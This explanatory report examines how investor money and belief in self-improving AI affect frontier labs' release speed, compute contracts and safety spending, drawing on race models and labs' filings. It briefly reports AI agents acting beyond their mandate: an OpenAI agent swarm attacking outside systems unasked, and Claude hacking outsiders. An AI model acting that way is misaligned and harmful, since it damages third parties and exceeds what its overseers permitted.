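# How investor belief in self-improving AI affects AI companies' release speed, compute spending and safety work

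## Self-improving AI as an investment story, and how AI labs are financed

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, include Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and xAI. They need enormous amounts of compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run models, and they pay for much of it with investors' money. Part of their pitch to investors is the self-improvement story, the claim that AI will soon do much of the work of building better AI and that whoever leads when that process starts will be hard to catch.

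Investors' money and the story of self-improving AI affect how fast frontier labs release models, how much compute they buy in advance, and how much they spend on safety. People who study the industry disagree about the size of the effect, and about whether it raises or lowers safety spending.

### Partial automation and the closed loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, which then do more of that work. It comes in degrees. Under partial automation, AI writes code and runs experiments while people choose what to try and judge the results. In a closed loop, or full recursive self-improvement, a model designs, trains and tests its successor with almost no human involvement, and the successor then does the same.

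Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it has partly automated AI development but does not have AI that improves itself without human help. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and in that quarter a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code rather than measuring their value.

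People still choose the problems, and the evidence on whether models could do this is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better in 64% of cases for the best model of April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

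The gap between "most of the work" and "all of it" is larger than it sounds. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous. The other 20% takes as long as before, so research runs at most five times as fast. At 95% the limit is twenty. It disappears only as the human share approaches zero, and from then on the supply of compute sets the pace. (Five is not an estimate of Anthropic's present speed-up: 80% of the code is not 80% of the work, and the company already finds that human review of code has become a bottleneck.)

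Partial automation and a closed loop are very different for an investor. Partial automation makes a lab more productive, but its rivals can use coding agents too. A closed loop might turn a lead of a few months into one that keeps growing with little further help.

### From thought experiment to pitch

The idea of self-improving AI is much older than the AI industry. In a 1965 paper, excerpted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, those could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

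Good's argument leaves open how fast self-improvement would go and whether it would eventually slow down. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later framed this as a question about the returns a machine gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. Growth accelerates if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but slows if improvements get harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them.

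The commercial version of Good's argument adds a claim about competitors, which Anthropic was making by 2023. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's pitch to investors, Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. Anthropic told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

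That passage is about automating the economy, not AI research, and a lead could last without self-improving AI because the leader earns more and can buy more compute. But the passage resembles the later story in describing a short window, a large sum needed now, and a prize that latecomers cannot win.

The forecast has had a mixed record. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), the research group Epoch AI judged open models such as DeepSeek to be not far behind in quality, which fits poorly with "too far ahead". But in the same analysis, Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's AI compute.

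In 2025 the labs began to talk publicly about self-improvement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the June essay *The Gentle Singularity* that AI's help with AI research was already "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and in October he set a target of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July, on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, that the company had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves. Investors also heard ordinary financial forecasts. Fortune reported that Anthropic told investors in August 2025 that it could take in as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028. By the following autumn, Anthropic had combined self-improvement with its financial case in its S-1, the filing for a public share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read "closing the loop" as the core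 of the filing's business plan.

### Where the money comes from

A lab has to pay for compute before it can sell what the compute produces. Besides its own sales, it can draw on four sources of funding, and Anthropic has used all four.

AI labs first raise money in private rounds, in which venture funds and other large investors buy new shares at a negotiated price. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). Its valuation had reached $380 billion by February 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and in May it announced a $65 billion round at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The $965 billion is a "post-money" valuation, which includes the new cash, so the $65 billion bought roughly 6.7% of the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue, the recent pace of sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to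 $47 billion in May 2026.

Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. Such suppliers are the labs' second source of funding, and an unusual one. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, for non-voting stakes of 14.6% and 13.4%. Amazon made part of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell Claude for a fee, and sell competing models. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with them by 2036, so much of what they invest may come back to them as rent.

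The third source is debt and leases for data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute. Someone else pays for the building and the chips, often with borrowed money, and recovers the cost from the lab's payments. For the lab, a long lease works much like a loan, because it gets to use the data centre now and owes fixed sums later. Sometimes the supplier is also the lender. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment and also offers financing to help it pay the rent.

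The last stage is a sale of shares to the public. A company that wants to do this in the United States must first file a prospectus with the securities regulator on Form S-1. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Its cover states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had aimed for, amid worry about an AI bubble, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026).

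Reports of the sale give different totals because it had several parts. The figures below come from the closing announcement by Anthropic (2026).

| Part of the November 2026 sale | Shares at $83 | Gross proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering to the public | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares, which the underwriting banks had an option to buy | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
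| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders who sold stock, and Anthropic expects to keep around $117 billion after fees. Zinner points out that Google's $10 billion purchase and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase count toward financing that the two companies had already agreed to provide. Excluding these purchases, the sale added roughly $104 billion to what Anthropic could already draw on.

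The other labs are in different positions:

- OpenAI is still private. It closed a record round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, said in June that it had submitted a confidential S-1, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and by December had a reduced target of $1.25 trillion for its private valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).
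- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and relies on its parent for money and machines. Epoch AI's best guess is that it uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute.
- xAI is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in its own share sale in June 2026, a figure from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It also earns rent from a rival: Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the use of xAI's data centres.

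### From story to decisions

Release speed means both how soon one model follows another and how long a lab spends on testing between the end of training and the launch. A compute commitment is a contract that obliges a lab to pay for computing capacity in future years, whether or not its sales grow. Safety spending is the money, staff and compute used to test models, align them (get them to act as their developers intend), secure them against theft and misuse, and monitor them in use. Published figures rarely cover all of this, so it matters what each one includes.

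The causal chain to test is that the self-improvement story brings in capital, the capital lets a lab take on obligations, and those obligations then shape its decisions on releases, further compute and safety. The obligations are contracts for compute and shareholders' expectations of growth. Compute commitments appear in the chain as both obligations and decisions, because a contract that a lab signs freely this year commits it to payments that constrain it in later years.

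Each step in this argument could be wrong. For example, investors may be paying for present sales and treating self-improvement as a bonus, in which case they would have invested as much without it. Anthropic's revenue makes that quite plausible. But Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast*, also saw fear of missing out in the rush to join the May funding round.

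Raising capital does not necessarily create obligations. Shareholders have no right to repayment, and a lab can leave the money in the bank. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still held $131 billion. A lab can also order compute first and then raise money to pay for it. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the proceeds of the sale will help to meet them.

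A lab with financial obligations may still be free to decide as it likes. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw their financing, but Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to press the company. A lab might also hurry for reasons unrelated to its investors, such as competition. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a lab pausing alone would mostly change which lab is ahead. The same concern applies to pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Google DeepMind is a rough comparison because it has no separate investors to satisfy. If it releases models as fast as OpenAI does, rivalry probably explains more of that speed than fundraising does.

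Four views of the whole matter recur, and they overlap in places: a boom can ruin its investors and still leave something useful behind.

- Investor money speeds up releases and squeezes safety, in a race to the bottom where each firm cuts safety because its rivals may do so.
- Commercial success pays for safety and gives a careful lab the standing to start a race to the top, in which firms copy a rival's safety practices to win staff, customers or trust.
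- Self-improvement is chiefly a sales story, and it is leading to overbuilding (more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost) and then to a bust, after which labs face a financing constraint and cannot raise money for spending they would otherwise choose, safety included.
- Speculation builds useful things, and the data centres and methods will outlast the losses even if consolidation, the reduction of many firms to a few through failure, merger or purchase, leaves them in fewer hands.

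## The case that investor money speeds the race and squeezes safety

Critics of the labs argue that investors back whichever company looks likely to win, and that a company that depends on looking like the winner will shorten its safety testing rather than give up its lead. Karpf (2026) makes this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replying to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

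Karpf's premise is that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", meaning that companies build what the market rewards unless regulation changes the rewards. A handful of companies are now racing for market share and "investor cash" with little to restrain them, which Karpf calls a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincerely worried about AI but puts his commercial ambitions first. As evidence, Karpf cites the share sale that Anthropic was then preparing, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

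Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes part of this argument. He warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build AI. He proposes slowing down together and making labs compete on safety. His admission carries some weight because he headed a company that was about to sell shares. It also supports his case for rules that would bind his competitors, and Karpf thinks those rules would all suit Anthropic.

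The share sale is weaker evidence than it looks, because postponing it would not have slowed Anthropic's rivals. By late November, Anthropic had sacrificed speed more directly by delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, according to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026).

Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit about three months before writing the letter, is otherwise critical of the company. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might put Anthropic behind. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

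Other people have left with similar complaints. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety when he left for Anthropic in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a letter that it was hard to let values govern actions, though he did not give his reason for leaving in the letter, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

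The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first stage of building a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint was that the labs' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from that company's valuation, though he still owns a stake in OpenAI.

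These accounts agree about the pressure, but people who are content with their employer rarely publish letters about it, and Coxon and Zarkesh worked on building models, not on safety. More importantly, none of the four blames investors directly. Leike blames products, Coxon blames the race, and Zarkesh mostly blames a belief inside Anthropic that it is more trustworthy than its rivals. That belief would push Anthropic to stay ahead even if it had no shareholders.

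### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote down a simple model that later work on AI races still cites. It has these parts:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so every bit of precaution costs position.
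- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more teams differ in skill and the less often skimping on safety changes the winner. Risk-taking decides the race when μ is small.

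Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases and its AI is now riskier by ε. Gain and cost balance at

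s = μ / (en),

or at total safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The leader then sets s = Δ/e, up to 1, which is the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to cut its own safety and overtake.

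The table applies the paper's formulas to five cases and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

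More hostility never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With hostility (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against four others.

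Knowing how strong the teams are also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to gamble. But in the last row of the table, it is safer for all teams to know every team's strength than for each to know only its own.

### How belief alone can change a delay

Money can create "enmity" between labs even without hatred. If first place is worth V to a lab and second place is worth L, then its enmity, e, is 1 − L/V. A lab that expects to earn almost as much in second place as in first behaves like a friendly team.

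Suppose two equal labs each have a finished model and choose how long to delay its release for safety work, from 0 to 10 months. Each lab starts with a 50% chance of winning and loses 5 percentage points for every month it delays beyond its rival. The winning lab's model is safe with probability p = 0.8 + 0.02d, where d is that lab's delay in months. After a disaster, first and second place are both worth nothing.

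Suppose that both labs plan the same delay, and one of them considers waiting a month longer. It has a 50% chance of winning, and in that case its model is 2 points safer, which is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × V, or 0.01V. Against this, it is 5 points more likely to swap first place for second, which costs 0.05 × p × (V − L). Dividing by V, the extra month pays only if

0.01 ≥ 0.05 × p × (1 − L/V).

With no delay, p is 0.8, so labs start to wait once L/V passes 0.75. Waiting raises both p and the value of winning, which makes each further month harder to justify. When L/V is 0.8, labs wait all ten months.

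| Value of second place relative to first (L/V) | Delay that each lab chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | none | 20% |
| 0.77 | 3.5 months | 13% |
| 0.79 | 7.6 months | 5% |
| 0.80 or more | 10 months | 0% |

Now suppose both labs expect second place to be worth 85% of first, so both wait ten months. Then someone persuades them that AI will soon improve itself and that the leader will be out of reach, and they lower that estimate to 50%. Neither lab waits any longer, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%, even though the technology hasn't changed and the new belief may be false.

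The labs also do worse by their own standards when neither waits. At L/V = 0.5, each expects 0.6V, compared with 0.75V if both wait ten months. But either lab could get 0.8V by breaking an agreement to wait and releasing at once.

The sharp threshold comes from the numbers in the example, and nobody knows where it lies for real labs. Still, the example suggests that belief in self-improving AI need not always change behaviour. If labs already thought second place was worth half of first, they were not waiting anyway, so hearing that it is worth a fifth would make no difference.

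### Newer models of the trade-off

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for others. In the model, three labs advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. If the labs choose separately but speed has no effect on who wins the prize, it takes 55 months and the chance is 12%.

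On those figures, the prize accounts for about 91% of the difference in risk. Its share is 39% if one first makes each lab count all the danger it creates and then removes the prize. Gan reports an average of 65%.

These results depend on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the pull of the prize to whatever strength would make labs go that fast. The model therefore shows how strong the pull would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. The results are sensitive to that strength. If a head start counts for half as much, the same labs take 29 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%.

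Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value for them. The result most relevant to investors is that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they increase the danger on one side of the critical market size and reduce it on the other.

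Slowing down can also be a stable outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing regardless of circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and slowing down can be equilibria, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5% less by slowing down for a while than by racing at once, if its rival is never going to slow.

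Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that cheats with a hidden internal model can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that information adds danger, but the teams in their older model choose their safety level once and can't punish anyone, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to their situation.

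### Testing the assumptions

**Delay weakens a lab's position.** In the worked example, each month of delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If it lowered the chance by only 1 point, both labs would take the full ten months even if second place were worth nothing. The effect need not be large, and waiting may even help. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead to premature deployment, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

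One experiment suggests that people take more risks when they are falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Exploratory analysis found that players took the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after an opponent had taken it. This pattern is suggestive, but it was found only after the planned tests had failed, and unsafe moves in the game could harm only the player who made them.

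**The winner takes all, or nearly all.** A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, because fear of this could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Current leads look short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead.

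A lead that short has two opposite effects on the worked example. A lab that waited a month would probably lose first place, so the loss from waiting is much larger than 5 points. But being first for three weeks is worth little, so L/V is close to 1. Which effect is larger depends on whether a three-week lead can become permanent, which it might in a closed loop but probably wouldn't under partial automation. Most of the disagreement about the winner-takes-all premise is therefore about how near the closed loop is and how fast it would run.

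**A lab expects to survive a rival's mistake no better than its own if the mistake causes human extinction, but this is less true of smaller accidents.** Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's head of alignment reposted the message and said Coxon was right about the belief (Fortune, 2026). In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents caused a smaller accident by attacking outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal, and no other lab lost its business.

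If a lab keeps its second-place value L even when its rival's model fails, coming second is less bad for it. In the worked example, labs then start to delay at an L/V of 0.6 instead of 0.75. Labs that would all suffer if any one lab's model failed may therefore be less patient than labs that suffer only from their own mistakes, because the loser of the race is also exposed to the winner's mistakes.

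Labs are less willing to delay when they don't trust their rivals to be safe. If each lab thinks that its rival's model, after the same delay, is 10 percentage points less likely to be safe than its own, labs start to delay only when L/V passes 0.86. At 20 points the threshold is 1, so they do not wait at all, even if second place is worth almost as much as first. Each lab can sincerely believe that it is safer than its rivals, but they can't all be right. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, objects to this reasoning from lab leaders, who acknowledge that AI might destroy humanity but say that they can race more safely than the competition.

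**Safety and performance compete for time and compute**, but customers also want reliable models, and a lab that earns money from safety has less to trade off. Delay may also bring diminishing safety gains, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If the first month of delay in the paper's worked example added 5 points of safety instead of 2, labs would wait that month whenever second place was worth at least 38% as much as first. Labs in a realistic race might therefore keep the quick, obvious tests and drop slow safety research.

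Labs may respond to successful safety work by moving faster. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the racing labs kept the same speed. But they speed up because speed is now less dangerous, and the risk falls only to 66%.

### What investors add to the rivalry

None of these models includes investors, and labs would have reasons to race even without them. Zarkesh's former colleagues distrust OpenAI and China, and governments have their own rivalries. Investors matter only to the extent that they change the conditions under which labs compete.

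Investor money almost certainly adds competitors. Anthropic could not have paid for frontier models out of its early sales, so without outside capital there would probably be at least one fewer lab at the frontier. In Gan's model, racing labs put 11% of their compute into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% (the most the model allows) when there are four. Those jumps are too large to take literally, but their direction matches most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases.

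Investors may also lower L/V, whether or not the self-improvement story is true. If they believe that nobody can catch the leader, they will fund the leader and turn away the runner-up, which then can't buy the compute for its next model and falls behind. A lab that foresees this has good reason to fear second place even if its own researchers think recursive self-improvement is decades off.

So far investors have not acted this way. In the spring of 2026 they valued OpenAI and Anthropic similarly and funded both. But similar valuations do not prove that second place is safe for investors, because two labs with equal chances of winning would be worth the same today even if the loser stood to get very little.

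A more familiar complaint is that shareholders are impatient. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that quarterly pressure on public companies leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. Anthropic has been public only since November 2026, so there is hardly any record to check this against. In the models, impatience matters less than the prize for winning. Gan's racing labs accept another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points, and 7.5 of those points come from competition for that prize. Doubling the rate at which the labs discount the future would raise that threshold to only 9 points. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatience favours racing only when the danger grows as the leader gets further ahead of safety.

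Investors could even slow the race. An investor with equal stakes in both labs of the worked example would collect V + L whichever lab won, and would want both to wait the full ten months at any value of L/V. Google partly fits this description, since it owns DeepMind and a stake in Anthropic. But that stake gives it no voting rights, and an owner with most of its money in one lab still wants that lab to win.

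## The case that commercial success pays for safety

Anthropic's founders joined the AI race even though they accept that it is dangerous. They argue that safety research requires the most capable models, that only a lab with a lot of capital can build those models, and that a successful lab can push its rivals to be more careful. If they are right, investment improves safety as well as speeding up AI development.

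### Why safety research might need a rich lab

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to know whether a method that works on one model still works on a bigger one. Anthropic argued that a lab has to develop models itself, because renting access to another company's model doesn't let researchers study its internals or change its training.

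This approach requires capital. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety strategy, warns that the company will lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it can't find enough compute or botches a major training run. The essay therefore calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the period before AI can do much of the research itself, subject to safety constraints.

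Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI down in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time, he argued, were too weak to deceive anyone or act as agents, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This supports the claim that safety research needs capable models, but it weakens the case Anthropic made in 2023. If researchers could learn so little about the most serious dangers from the models of 2023, the main benefit of building them was staying a frontier lab until more informative models arrived.

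A lab can also need a frontier model for research without needing to sell it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It could afford to do that while models were cheap. At present costs, a lab that sold nothing would need investors willing to wait years for a return.

Outsiders may also be able to do some of the research. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was starting to give evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, much the same access as its own staff. If that works, safety researchers won't always need to own a frontier lab, but they will still need a lab's permission.

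### What customers pay for

Some safety work makes models both better behaved and more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that showing the commercial value of such work would encourage other developers to invest in safety.

Businesses have particular reasons to want safe AI. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, keep data private and ignore text planted by an attacker. The analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects agent failures to lead to legal liability, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers.

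Anthropic has more to lose from a safety incident than most AI companies, because being the careful lab is part of its brand. It warns in its prospectus that any safety-related incident, "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault or frequency", could significantly damage the business (Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). That gives the company a reason to prevent incidents, but also to play them down. In one instance, it wrote to Congress that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei has agreed that it could have handled the matter better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

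There is little evidence that safety increases sales. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to spending data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But the data give no indication that safety was the reason, and the customers in the article are worried about cost. One chief executive calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

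Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon both helped and hurt its business. The company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the following days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios. But President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company warns investors that other customers may delay or drop purchases, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The downloads followed heavy publicity, so they are weak evidence that customers will keep choosing a company for its principles.

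### Benefits that nobody buys

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Customers pay for safety that protects them, but they have much less reason to pay for safety that protects strangers.

Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $30 million a year. It prevents $20 million of expected losses to customers, who will pay up to that amount for it, and $5 million of losses to the lab itself. It also prevents $200 million of losses to everyone else. Society gains $225 million for $30 million, but the lab gets back at most $25 million, so a lab that cares only about profit will skip the safeguard.

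Liability can close that gap, except for the largest disasters. If courts made the lab pay for 2.5% of the harm to outsiders, the safeguard would break even. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion a year, but its shareholders' expected loss is only $1 billion. Insurance is unlikely to cover the rest. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

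The table applies this reasoning to different kinds of safety work.

| Safety work | Who benefits most | Would customers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions reliably | The customer | Yes |
| Protecting the customer's data | The customer and people whose data it holds | Yes |
| Stopping attackers from hijacking a customer's agent | The customer | Yes |
| Stopping customers from using a model to attack others | Outsiders | Mostly no, and wrongful refusals annoy them |
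| Monitoring models used only inside the lab | Outsiders and the lab | Hardly, since they can't see it |
| Learning to control much more capable future models | Everyone, including rivals' customers | Hardly |

Amodei lists Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological weapons among the choices that were commercially very costly, which fits the fourth row. Data protection fits the second row. Mowshowitz mentions data-retention problems with the model Claude Fable among several reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. The two can conflict, because a lab that stores conversations to look for misuse protects outsiders but somewhat reduces its customers' privacy.

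Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough idea of which harms affect shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. This suggests that the company doesn't expect such harms to cost shareholders much. It doesn't show that Anthropic ignores them, because a prospectus is meant to warn investors. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else.

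### Recruits, methods and laws

Customers are only part of Amodei's argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

His main example is hiring. Many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this.

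Competition for researchers could reward safety work that customers won't pay for, because researchers may care about strangers and the future. Suppose a safety practice costs a lab $50 million a year, but without it the lab would have to pay 100 researchers an extra $600,000 each per year to attract them. The practice saves $60 million a year, more than it costs, even if no customer has heard of it. Rivals have the same reason to adopt it, and once they all have, any lab that drops it loses staff.

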